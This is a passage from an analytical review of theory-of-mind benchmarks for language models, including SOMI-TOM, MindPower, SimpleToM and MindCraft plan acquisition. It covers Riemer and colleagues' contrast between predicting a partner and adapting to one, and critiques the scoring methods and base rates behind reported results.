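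In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these benchmarks measure theory of mind at all. They had a language model translate each scene into a formal list of actions. A program then carried out the actions, skipping impossible ones, and recorded the result of each step. Answering from this record raised GPT-4o's score from 61.4% to 88.3% on MMToM-QA and from 41.8% to 88.8% on MuMA-ToM. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 21.5 and 30 points, respectively.

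Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose marks on the benchmarks mainly because they lose track of events, rather than because they reason poorly about beliefs. The results only partly support this, because the program's record includes which objects each character has seen and which remarks they have heard. The program therefore did part of the theory-of-mind task for the model, just as telling a model who saw the chocolate move would remove much of the test in Maxi's story.

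Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining errors. In 27 of them, the record was correct but the reasoning about minds was wrong. In one case, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, yet GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips. GPT-4V seems to have made much the same mistake.

### Three characters in Minecraft

*SOMI-TOM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses Minecraft, with three characters, Jack, Jane and John, all controlled by GPT-4o. In each of 35 games, the three gather materials and make a boat, chest, door or pickaxe. In 15 of them, Jane has secret instructions to hinder the others, for example by taking the crafting table or distracting them with irrelevant talk.

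The benchmark has 1,050 first-person questions, which interrupt the games. The model takes the place of one character and receives the conversation so far, the results of that character's actions, the recipe, and screenshots from their point of view. It then answers a question about what materials and tools it believes a character has. A third of the questions are about the model's own character.

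Another 175 questions come after the game, when the model receives a third-person video of the whole game with subtitles that include the results of everyone's actions. The questions cover what the group was trying to make, who first made a certain item, and what each character did.

All questions have three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The first-person model scores below are for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

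| | Own items | Others' items | All first-person | All third-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 70.3 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 82.9 |
| Average of the models | 54.6 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 66.9 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the average gaps between people and models, which are 40.1 percentage points in the first-person test and 26.4 in the third-person test. These averages include some weak models. Two small models scored between 36% and 50% in the third-person test, and without them the average gap there would be about 17 points. GPT-4o, the best model in both tests, trailed people by 30.5 points in the first person and 10.4 in the third. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results don't show how far current models trail people.

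Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-4o's first-person score by 23.9 points, probably because many of the questions require arithmetic. Fan and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that the models often failed to subtract materials used in crafting. In one example, an agent has 12 planks and uses 4 to make a crafting table, but the models still count 12. The models also failed to account for feedback from the game. For example, Jack set out to collect three logs and found only two, but a model counted three.

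Another error is more closely related to reasoning about other minds. When a character announced a plan to collect some logs and later reported finding fewer, the model still answered as if the plan had succeeded. The instructions had warned that starting to collect something does not guarantee getting it.

In the third-person test, some models wrongly inferred from the doors the group made that it was building a house, while others gave an early step, such as collecting logs, as the final goal. Models also confused Jack with John, or answered that John had placed a chest when he had only said he would. Fan and colleagues do not say how common each error was, so we can't tell which errors explain most of the gap.

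Most of the questions are only loosely connected to theory of mind. Three experts labelled the correct first-person answers using the game's record of what each character is carrying. If Jane used up her planks out of Jack's sight and said nothing, Jack should believe that she still has them. That belief would be wrong under a label based on the record, as probably happened with the blue wool in MindCraft. Some options, such as "no more than 6 oak logs", allow for what a character cannot know, but options that give exact quantities do not.

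"Who made the first chest?" is a question about events when it is asked in the third person. Only 35 of the 1,225 questions are about a goal, and the group has usually made the target item by the end of the video. No question type covers Jane's secret aim, which would have been the most interesting mental state to infer.

### Who chooses the question?

These tests give every model the same scene and question, and they don't penalize a model that understands people for navigating badly. But scores depend on how researchers present the scenes, so exact comparisons are only safe within a single study. On MuMA-ToM, for example, GPT-4o scored 50.6% for Shi and colleagues, 63.6% for Liao and colleagues and 41.8% for Yi and colleagues.

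The bigger limitation is that the test fixes in advance when to ask, what to ask and which answers are possible. Emily could have been looking for any of dozens of objects, but the question narrows them down to two, and it comes just when her movements reveal something. In the story of the mug, nobody asks A whether B saw it move, so A has to realise that this matters and act on it.

### Writing down what to do

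*MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces answer options with written responses. It uses 590 household scenes staged in two simulators. A model watches each scene in the role of a household robot and writes six things in order: what the robot perceives, what the robot and the people believe, what the robot wants, what it intends, what it decides, and a list of actions.

In 390 of the scenes, somebody has a false belief that the robot should correct. For example, Alice leaves an apple on the table, David puts it in the fridge, and Alice comes back and walks around. The reference answer is that Alice thinks the apple is on the table, and that the robot should bring it to her:

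walk(fridge), open(fridge), pick(apple), walk(Alice)

In the other 200 scenes, the robot has to work out a person's unstated goal and help with it. For example, someone might put a carrot on a cutting board and start searching for something, probably a knife.

Zhang and colleagues score the written beliefs and decisions by how similar they are to the annotators' answers. They score the actions in two ways. "Action correctness" is the share of the reference actions that also appear in the model's list. "Success rate" combines three ROUGE scores, which measure overlap between texts:

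Success rate = (2 × R1 + 3 × R2 + 5 × RL) ÷ 10

R1 counts matching single items, R2 counts matching neighbouring pairs, and RL measures the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both lists. If the model gets the first three actions right but wrongly ends with give(apple, Alice), its action correctness is 3/4. If we count each action as one item, R1 and RL are also 3/4 and R2 is 2/3, so the success rate is 72.5%.

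The success rate is calculated without running the robot's actions in a simulator, so it does not measure whether the robot succeeds. A robot that told Alice to look in the fridge would score zero on both measures, even though she would get her apple.

| | Success rate | Action correctness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19.4 | 26.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' trained model | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 2.5 |
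| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The nine trained human participants could probably help somebody like Alice more than about a quarter of the time. More likely, they thought of sensible actions that the annotators had not written down. The examples are also inconsistent. In the one that models receive with their instructions, the robot closes the dishwasher and hands over a mug, but the reference answer for Alice's apple includes neither closing the fridge nor handing over the apple. The trained model may lead the other models partly because it learned the annotators' habits.

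Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning about minds leads to better actions. GPT-4o's action correctness was 2.9% when it wrote out all six steps and 0.8% when it wrote only the decision and actions, but both scores are very low and the test set has only about 118 scenes. They also acknowledge that a model can choose the right action after misunderstanding the earlier part of a scene, as long as it knows where the object ended up. For example, to fetch the apple, the robot needs to know that Alice wants it and that it is in the fridge, but not whether Alice knows where it is.

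*S3IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model ask its own questions. The model must seat a group of simulated guests, so it interviews them about where and with whom they like to sit, explores the rooms and draws up a plan. The paper distinguishes this from theory of mind because the guests state their preferences openly. The interviews are also a fixed first stage, so the model does not have to work out that it needs to ask.

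## Predicting a partner and adapting to one are different abilities

In the story of the mug, A could correctly predict that B will walk to the cupboard, yet let B make the trip without saying anything. A benchmark that scores only predictions would give A full marks. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models have this flaw, and call them "broken".

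The flaw rarely matters with people, because we assume that someone who expects a friend to look in the wrong place will use that expectation when deciding what to do. A language model's answer to one question may not influence its answer to another, so Riemer and colleagues want researchers to measure prediction and adaptation separately.

### Two definitions

Suppose A and B interact for T rounds, starting from a state s₁. Each follows a policy, written π, which is a rule for choosing actions given what has happened so far. B's policy is π_B, and A's model of it is π̂_B. B's real actions are a₁ to a_T, and A's predictions of them are â₁ to â_T. Riemer and colleagues define the loss, or error, in literal theory of mind as:

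L_literal(s₁, π̂_B, π_B, T) = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

The function φ converts actions into whatever the test is about, and D measures how far apart the two results are. In the simplest case, φ leaves the actions unchanged and D is the percentage of wrong predictions. φ can also convert actions into the beliefs or intentions behind them, so the definition covers questions such as where Maxi thinks his chocolate is.

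They measure functional theory of mind by A's regret, which is the reward A missed by not playing as well as possible against this particular partner:

Δ_functional(s₁, π_A, π_B, T) = Σ (r*_t − r_t), summed over rounds 1 to T

Here r_t is the reward A received in round t, and r*_t is the reward A would have received under the best policy against B. A's predictions don't appear in this formula.

A third number, which connects the two, is the regret A would have had if it had always made the best response to its own predictions. For an agent that acts on its predictions, this equals its actual regret. If a model's actual regret is much higher, it could have done better by acting on its predictions.

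### Knowing that rock is coming

In a game of rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Player B plays rock in all 100 rounds. Player A wrongly expects scissors in the first round and correctly expects rock in the other 99.

If A acted on these predictions, it would tie the first round by playing rock, then win 99 times with paper. Its regret would be 1 point, or 0.01 per round. Suppose A instead ties the first round, then plays rock, paper and scissors 33 times each. It wins 33 rounds, loses 33 and finishes with 0 points. 99% of its predictions are still correct, but its regret is 100 points, or 1 per round.

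Riemer and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in their early experiments. Mixing the three moves evenly is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, so no opponent can exploit it. This strategy is sensible against an expert but very poor against someone who always chooses rock.

In the full experiment, each game lasted 100 rounds and the partner always made the same move, chosen at random beforehand. The models received the rules, the payoffs and the history of the game. The researchers asked each model for its own move and its prediction of the partner's move in separate prompts. They compared the models with a simple program that began without knowing the payoffs, tried each move and recorded its payoff. The program predicted the partner's next move by counting the partner's past moves.

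| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, completing a transcript | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, answering a question | 59.6% | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2, given its own prediction | 94.6% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3 70B, reasoning step by step | 39.3% | 0.91 | 0.21 |
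| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 32B model | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, is a good example of the difference. It predicted the partner nearly as well as the program did but played about as badly as a player choosing at random.

The two Mixtral rows show that the result also depends on how researchers elicit a prediction. In the first row, Mixtral completed a transcript in which the partner had repeated the same move, an easy pattern for a text predictor to continue. When it had to answer a question about the partner's next move, its accuracy fell to 59.6%. Some of the "strong" literal theory of mind may therefore be skill at continuing repetitive text.

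Mistral Large 2 did much better when its prompt included its own prediction, coming close to the simple program. The gap was therefore small for at least one model in this game, but it remained larger in other games. In Battle of the Sexes, the two players score only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. With the same method, Mistral Large 2 had a regret of 1.72 points per round in that game, compared with 0.42 if it had followed its predictions.

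### Playing well while predicting badly

The last two rows of the table show the opposite pattern. The distilled DeepSeek model, a smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, played slightly better than the simple program but correctly predicted its partner's constant move only 63.7% of the time. Riemer and colleagues call this puzzling and suggest that training a model to reason may damage its ability to predict.

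Another possible explanation, suggested by the Llama-3 result, is that reasoning at length about a partner who always plays rock leads a model to expect a clever change of plan. Llama-3 was not trained in the same way as the DeepSeek model, but it also predicted badly and played fairly well when told to reason step by step. The comparison isn't exact, because the DeepSeek model saw the real names of the moves, while Llama-3 saw neutral letters and had to work out from the payoffs which one beat which.

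The DeepSeek model's success did not extend to a partner who responded to its moves. When the partner always played whatever would have beaten the model's previous move, the model's regret rose to 0.91 and its predictions were right only 38.6% of the time, not much better than guessing.

The researchers also used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect, but those results are harder to trust. Under the published payoffs, defecting is the best reply to a partner who always makes the same move, whichever move that is. A rational player should therefore lose no points by predicting that move wrongly, but the paper reports substantial losses. It also reports that the DeepSeek model lost 4.79 points per round against a partner who copied its previous move, although the worst possible play would lose only about 3. The rock-paper-scissors figures are consistent with that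 game's payoffs and are more reliable.

The original finding of poor play also no longer holds for newer models. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) had models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, under the same conditions as an earlier study with 411 people. Some bots followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats the opponent's last one. Others tracked patterns in their opponent's play. Leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro won more often than people did, and against more complex bots.

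### Evidence from stories

Two text benchmarks had already shown that models can identify a belief and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

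| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

None of these models is current, and the first two date from 2024. The later ones narrowed the gap without closing it, and GPT-5, released in 2025, did worse than the older o1-preview on both behaviour and judgement.

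A score of 15% on a question with two options indicates a systematic mistake. The models seem to judge Mary's behaviour by what they themselves know about the chips, much as younger children expect Maxi to go where the chocolate really is. Or they may take "reasonable" to mean "a good idea" and answer that buying mouldy chips is not reasonable. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models and none scored above 30%, which makes this second explanation less likely to be the whole one.

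Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped a great deal, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state barely helped. The model could evidently use the fact that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it often failed to consider it without being reminded of it.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar effect in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. A reminder raised its behaviour score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Showing it a related question with the answer also improved its predictions of behaviour, but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap is also not universal, since on OpenToM, another set of stories, the three models tested scored between 0.8 points worse and 8.5 points better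 on identifying attitudes than on using beliefs.

SimpleToM supports only the premise of Riemer's argument, that a model may not carry one inference over to the next. It doesn't test how a model adapts its own actions. Predicting that Mary will pay means predicting someone else's behavior, which counts as literal theory of mind under the formal definition.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses "functional" to mean predicting how a conversation will continue. Most of the 14 models it tested could infer a speaker's mental state from a conversation at least 80% of the time. Most did no better than chance at choosing the continuation from four options when given only a description of that mental state. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83% on this second task, so this kind of gap is not a fixed limit of language models.

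### Who needs help?

*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) presents Thinking for Doing, a benchmark that comes closer to testing action. It converts about 500 false-belief stories into choices about whom to help. In one, Owen leaves a suit in a cupboard, and Nathan moves it to a basket after Owen has gone. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The benchmark replaces the original question of where Owen will look with the question of which character would benefit most from information, to which the answer is Owen.

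GPT-4 scored 93% on the original questions and 50% on the new ones. Google's PaLM 2-L fell from 87% to 30%. Guessing would score 50% on the old questions and about 26% on the new ones. When 20 people tried a sample of around 80 stories, at least 19 of them agreed on the answer in more than 90% of cases. The models date from the summer of 2023, so these scores are out of date.

The researchers then gave the models hints. Telling them where Owen would look helped considerably, as did telling them that the information was about an object's location. Clarifying the room's layout made little difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was working out which of many possible inferences mattered. The improvement from the second hint suggests that the question's vagueness was part of the problem, though people coped with it.

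A prompt called Foresee and Reflect gave similar guidance without revealing the answer. The model had to predict what each character would do next and what problems they might face, then consider which action would help. GPT-4's score rose from 50% to 71%. When the researchers replaced its predictions with irrelevant ones, such as a character going to bed for no reason, the score fell to 42%.

This is a choice of action, but only in a story where Owen never responds and the correct answer is always the person who left before the object moved. Juneja and colleagues report a related gap in a simulated household, where several models did much better on questions about beliefs than on the tasks.

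### Does adapting require a model of the partner's mind?

The simple program outplayed most of the language models in Riemer and colleagues' games by trying different moves and repeating the ones that earned rewards. It did not represent beliefs or intentions. If low regret measured theory of mind, the program would have more of it than Llama-3 70B, which seems implausible.

Riemer and colleagues accept that an agent can adapt without an explicit model of its partner. They think an ability should be defined by the problem it solves, not by how an agent solves it. They point out that reinforcement learning can produce the same behaviours with or without a model of the world, so requiring a model would add nothing.

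Their reply works if the agent has time to learn, but its first response to a new situation may depend on how the agent works. After B has made several wasted trips, a program that learns from rewards might discover that telling B about a moved mug saves time. An agent that tracks what B has seen could tell B the first time. A partner who always plays rock can't reveal this difference, because it has no beliefs that could be wrong. A test needs situations in which past rewards are a poor guide, such as two partners who have behaved identically but have seen different things.

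Repeating the same choice can look like adaptation. In one version of Battle of the Sexes, the partner copies the model's previous choice, so a model that always chose its preferred option would get the top reward in nearly every round without using any information about its partner. Mistral Large 2, given three examples of good reasoning, had a regret of only 0.03 in this game. It could have achieved that score by understanding the partner or by repeating the same choice.

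Riemer and colleagues propose a way to identify games that require adaptation. They take the best policy against one partner, use it against another, and measure the average regret, which is the number of points lost compared with the best policy against the second partner. In rock-paper-scissors with fixed partners, the average regret is 1 point per round, so a player has to adapt. In the prisoner's dilemma with fixed partners, it is 0 under the published payoffs, because always defecting is the best policy against every partner. The measure is useful for ruling out games like this, but a high value only shows that partners behave differently, not that they have different beliefs.

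*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower definition of theory of mind. An agent's behaviour must be consistent with modelling what others know and want, updating those models from evidence, and using them to make decisions. The definition still does not require any particular mechanism, but a high reward alone is not enough to meet it.

Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors study suggests that a player can combine learning from rewards with predicting an opponent. They used an AI system to search for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The best simple programs for both people and Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked which moves had earned rewards and what the opponent tended to do. Gemini's program had the more sophisticated model of the opponent. Wang and colleagues caution that a program can reproduce a player's choices without working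 as the player does. The programs also model an opponent's habits, which are simpler than an opponent's beliefs.

### When the failure is in the planning

A model may also understand its partner but fail for an unrelated reason. Riemer and colleagues tested this by telling Llama-3 70B exactly what its partner would do next. The model's regret in rock-paper-scissors was still 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising its score, compared with 0.08 for the program.

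Removing the history of earlier rounds made the model much worse. It had the partner's next move and the payoff table, but its regret was 1.28, higher than from choosing at random. It only had to find the winning reply to a known move, so it failed at using the payoff table rather than at inferring what the partner was thinking. Riemer and colleagues trace much of the problem to reasoning over long prompts. Their results show that good predictions don't guarantee good play, but high regret is poor evidence that a model lacks theory of mind.

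Teamwork can fail for even more reasons. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark based on failures in teams of AI agents, separates an agent's misjudgments of what a partner knows from problems with tools, communication rules or system design. It also notes that capable models sometimes coordinate poorly even when helping has no downside for them. Such a model might still know exactly what its partner needs.

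### Why keep the prediction tests?

Riemer and colleagues consider several objections to their conclusion, including that AI agents should aim for a game-theoretic equilibrium instead of adapting to each partner. They agree that this makes sense when every participant is an AI system playing optimally, but people often don't play optimally, and a helpful assistant has to work with the person it has. They also recognise that a model that adapts well to people could exploit them, and they see this as another reason to measure the ability.

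Another objection is that extra training would easily fix the failures in such simple games. They reply that companies rarely retrain a model for each user, so it has to adapt from the conversation itself. They concede that literal theory of mind may be enough when a model only advises a person who makes the decisions, but they say people would usually want a recommendation as well as a prediction.

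Calling the benchmarks "broken" still goes too far. If A lets B walk to the empty cupboard, we can't tell from the result alone whether A misjudged what B believed or knew and kept quiet, but we can find out by asking A what B believes. Riemer's own results are informative because they include predictions alongside regret, and Saxena and colleagues likewise recommend publishing separate scores for recognising mental states and for using them.

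Accuracy alone can still mislead, because some wrong predictions lead to worse results than others. Suppose B plays paper. If A expects rock, it plays paper and ties, but if it expects scissors, it plays rock and loses. Both predictions are equally wrong, but A scores one point lower with the second.

The timing of the question matters too. In SimpleToM, reminding a model of its answer about Mary's awareness sharply improved its later answers. Just before A acts, asking it what B believes could similarly prompt it to speak up. It is safer to ask after the action, or to ask a separate copy of the model that has seen the same events.

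## From a partner's mental state to a joint plan

In rock-paper-scissors, knowing the other player's next move is enough to choose the best reply, but most shared tasks take more work. A MindCraft player who realises that their partner is stuck still has to decide which recipe the partner needs, and may need a different one in return. In 2023, Bara and colleagues built a test of this problem, called collaborative plan acquisition. Using all 160 MindCraft games, old and new, they had models fill in the missing parts of the two players' recipes.

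### One plan, two incomplete copies

The joint plan is the complete recipe for a game, written as a graph:

P = (V, E)

The graph's nodes, V, are the materials in the game, and its edges, E, are arrows from each ingredient to whatever it helps make. The researchers call it an AND-graph because a player needs all of a material's ingredients before making it.

Each player i starts with a partial plan, P_i = (V, E_i), which shows every material but only some of the arrows. The player's missing edges are the ones in the joint plan that their own plan lacks:

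Missing edges of i = E \ E_i

Bara and colleagues assume that the two partial plans together contain the whole joint plan, so whatever one player lacks, the other has.

A model in A's place gets the video from A's viewpoint, the chat and A's partial plan. In Task 1, it has to find the edges missing from A's plan. In Task 2, it has to find which of A's edges are missing from B's plan.

Suppose a plan has six materials and five edges. A knows edges 1 to 3, and B knows edges 3 to 5.

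| Edge | Ingredient → product | In A's plan | In B's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue wool → emerald block | Yes | No |
| 2 | Cobblestone → emerald block | Yes | No |
| 3 | Oak planks → blue wool | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Red wool → cobblestone | No | Yes |
| 5 | Green wool → cobblestone | No | Yes |

Partner A knows that the emerald block needs blue wool and cobblestone, but not how to make cobblestone. Partner B can make both ingredients but doesn't know what to do with them.

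For Task 1, the model has to come up with edges 4 and 5. Any material could be an ingredient of any other, which gives 6 × 5 = 30 possible edges, or 27 without the three that A already has. For Task 2, the model only has to pick edges 1 and 2 from A's three.

If B did Task 2, the answer would be edges 4 and 5, the same edges A has to find in Task 1. B could pick them from a list of three, while A has to search through 27. This is why Bara and colleagues recommend that each partner work out what the other is missing and share it, and ask about what they are missing themselves.

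MindCraft's original knowledge question is narrower than Task 2. It covers only whether the partner knows how to make one particular material, which the player answering may not know how to make either, while Task 2 covers every edge in the player's own plan. The label for the original question is a player's answer, whereas the labels for the plan tasks come from what the software showed the partner at the start, so no player can misreport them.

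The new label has a different weakness. It stays fixed throughout each game, but the main results come from predictions made at the end. If A has explained the emerald block to B by then, B knows edges 1 and 2, but the label still counts them as missing. A model that correctly tracked B's knowledge would therefore lose marks. To score well, it must instead infer what B did not know at the start, and A's explanation is good evidence of that.

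### Dialogue moves and three stages of training

Dialogue moves are labels that annotators gave to the chat messages to describe their purpose. They fall into 35 categories, some with slots for the materials or tools involved. "How do you make blue wool?" is an inquiry about a recipe, with blue wool in the slot. "Red and green make cobblestone" is a statement of a recipe and has three slots.

Bara and colleagues trained their model in three stages:

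1. A network learns to predict the partner's dialogue moves.
2. The researchers freeze that network, so that it stops changing, and pass its internal numbers to three more networks. Each of these learns to answer one of MindCraft's questions, about completed tasks, knowledge or the current task.
3. The researchers freeze these networks too, and a final network learns to predict the missing edges. It can receive internal numbers from any combination of the earlier ones.

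The second stage produced the gains on MindCraft's original questions described earlier. On completed tasks, the moves helped most when the model also had the chat and the video, raising its score from 32.7 to 59.3. On the other two questions, they helped most when it otherwise had only the chat, raising its score from 45.3 to 56.2 on knowledge and from 3.0 to 12.1 on the current task. For the current task, the model scored slightly higher with the moves alone (14.9) than with the moves plus the chat, the video or both. The network apparently got little from the messages once it had a summary of their purpose.

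The gain on knowledge is less impressive than it looks, because a model could score about 54 by always answering "yes", by far the most common answer in the enlarged dataset. The models scored below that without dialogue moves and only slightly above it with them.

### What the extra inputs added

The researchers tried every combination of the four extra inputs on both plan tasks. The table below shows some of the F1 scores, out of 100, calculated by pooling the edges from all the test games.

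| Extra input | Task 1: own missing edges | Task 2: partner's missing edges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 71.3 |
| Dialogue moves | 16.7 | 71.4 |
| Completed tasks | 20.4 | 72.5 |
| Knowledge | 19.0 | 74.4 |
| Current task | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| Current task and dialogue moves | 19.8 | 75.0 |
| All four | 17.4 | 73.5 |

The highest scores in any combination were 21.0 on Task 1 and 75.0 on Task 2. Averaging the F1 scores of separate games gives similar results, with the best model reaching 24.3 on Task 1 and 74.7 on Task 2.

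Bara and colleagues emphasise that the best result on Task 2 came from using both the current task and dialogue moves as extra inputs, and conclude that predicting intentions is important for coordinating plans. But adding the moves to the current task raised the score by only half a point, which is well within the variation between training runs, and adding the moves alone raised it by almost nothing.

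The model did worse with all the inputs than with one well-chosen input. The network for completed tasks seems to be the main reason. Adding completed tasks lowered the Task 2 score for five of the six combinations that included knowledge, the current task or both, and left the sixth almost unchanged. Whether a player has already made blue wool is a weak clue to which recipes their partner lacks, and a network trained on around a hundred games can easily learn false patterns from an irrelevant input.

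The two additional networks that helped most on Task 2 dealt with what the partner knew and what they were doing. This pattern is the best evidence in the study that modelling a partner's mind helps. If the networks improved the score only by making the model larger, the one for completed tasks should have helped as much as the others.

This result calls for caution, though. The final network receives the numbers that an earlier network computed before answering, rather than a statement such as "B doesn't know how to make cobblestone". Those numbers could contain anything that was useful for that answer. The knowledge network had also been trained on a question very close to Task 2, so we would expect it to help. And 75.0 is the best result from 15 combinations, so luck probably contributed to the 3.7-point gain.

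### A rule that knows nothing about the partner

In the emerald example, a program could do Task 2 by marking all of A's edges as missing from B's plan, without looking at the video or the chat. It would find both of the missing edges and wrongly include one that B has:

Precision = 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67  
Recall = 2 ÷ 2 = 1  
F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 1 ÷ (0.67 + 1) = 0.80

This is higher than any score in the study. The same approach to Task 1 would mark all 27 candidates, only two of which are right, and get an F1 of 0.14. So the large difference between the models' scores on the two tasks could come mostly from the number of wrong candidates.

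The rule's performance on the real games would depend on the base rate p, the share of a player's edges that the partner lacks. The rule's recall is always 1 and its precision is p, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p).

| Share of A's edges that B lacks | F1 of the rule |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 55% | 0.71 |
| 60% | 0.75 |
| 67% | 0.80 |

The rule would match the simplest model if the base rate were about 55%, and would match the best model if it were 60%. Bara and colleagues do not report the base rate. In one recorded game, a player had three recipes for combining materials, two of which the partner lacked. If only the edges in those recipes count, the base rate is 67%. The player also had four edges for mining, which the software never hides. If those count too, the base rate falls to 40%, but a model could still score 0.80 by learning to mark every combining edge and no mining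 edge.

One game can't establish the average share of missing edges, and the result also depends on how the researchers calculated F1. They say the score measures how well a model predicts whether an edge is missing, which suggests the ordinary formula. But if they averaged the scores for "missing" and "not missing", weighted by how common each was, as they had for MindCraft's questions, a rule that always predicts "missing" would score only 0.53 at a base rate of 67%. A model that scored 0.71 or 0.75 would then have learned something substantial.

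A figure above 70 is not evidence of reasoning about a partner until somebody reports the base rate and the rule's score. The differences between the models are more informative because all of them were tested on the same edges, but those differences are only a few points.

Even a model that clearly beat the rule might be making a very simple inference. If B asks how to make an emerald block, B probably lacks that recipe. Inferring this does count as working out what a partner knows, but B's question makes it almost explicit. Harder cases, such as inferring that B doesn't know a recipe because B keeps walking past the right ingredients, would need a separate score.

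Task 1 is also easier than the 2023 scores suggest. After further training on each task, Mistral-7B, the language model that later reached the human scores on two of MindCraft's questions, scored about 76 on a player's own missing edges and 79 on the partner's. By the end of a game, the partner has often typed out the recipes that the player lacked, so a model that reads the chat well can copy many of them. The earlier network could not do this even when given the dialogue moves, which spell out the ingredients.

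Training Mistral-7B only on MindCraft's questions about mental states did not improve its very low scores on the plan tasks. This could mean that learning to report a partner's mental state does not carry over to planning. But the model's answers were often in the wrong format or wrong about what counted as a recipe, and these errors could have hidden an improvement.

### Changing one's mind

A model that guides a real partner has to make predictions during the game, so Bara and colleagues also tracked the predictions for Task 2 as each game progressed. The scores tended to rise as the models saw more of the game, and the models with extra inputs continued to score higher than the one without.

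They also measured how stable the predictions were, in two ways. The first is the number of times a model changes its mind about whether an edge is missing. The second adds up the changes in its confidence:

Accumulated change = Σ |c_t − c_(t−1)|

Here c_t is the probability the model assigns at time t to the edge being missing. Suppose this probability goes from 0.9 to 0.4 and then to 0.8. If the model predicts that the edge is missing whenever the probability is above 0.5, its prediction has changed twice, and the accumulated change in probability is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The predictions of the models with extra inputs changed significantly less often, and their confidence changed by smaller amounts. The paper shows these results only as curves.

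Stability is worth having, because an assistant that keeps reversing itself would be annoying to work with. But the program that marks every edge as missing is perfectly stable, and changing one's mind is sometimes correct. When A explains a recipe, B learns it, and a good partner should update its view of what B knows. The measure counts that update as instability because the labels are fixed at the start of the game.

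### Prediction without a plan

The definition describes agents that communicate to acquire a plan, but the models again only make predictions about recorded games, without sending messages or carrying out any steps. The recommendation to tell partners what they are missing is therefore a reasonable inference from the scores, but the study did not test it.

An agent could also send its whole recipe without predicting what its partner lacks. In the emerald example, A could type out all three edges. B would then have the complete plan and would have read only one edge they already knew. Predicting what B lacks is worthwhile only if messages are slow, limited or distracting, or if the plan is much longer. A live test could measure the benefit of prediction by comparing a model that chooses what to send with one that sends its whole recipe.

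Each game also has a single correct plan. Bara and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future graphs include alternatives, so that a player could make blue wool either from oak planks or from something else. This would change the task considerably, because an edge missing from a partner's graph would no longer always be worth telling them about. B might lack one recipe for blue wool but not need it, because B knows another.

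The study also assumes shared goals. The researchers note that people may talk differently to an AI partner. They expect more repetition, confirmation and correction, because artificial agents often see and understand less than people do. A model trained on conversations between two people who understood each other quickly may not be prepared for these exchanges.

### Filling the gaps in an instruction

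A test can also require the agent to produce the plan itself, as in *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025). The paper's Instruction Inference task takes place on a small grid with walls, locked doors, coloured keys and several gems. A simulated person, the principal, wants one of the gems, walks a few steps and asks for help without saying which gem. The tested agent has to work out which one the principal wants, fetch keys or open doors, and describe what the principal should do next.

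In one scenario, the principal walks to a red door and asks, "Can you get the red key?" To reach the gem beyond the red door, the principal must also pass through a yellow door. An agent that followed the request literally would leave the principal stuck at the yellow door, so the right response is to bring both keys.

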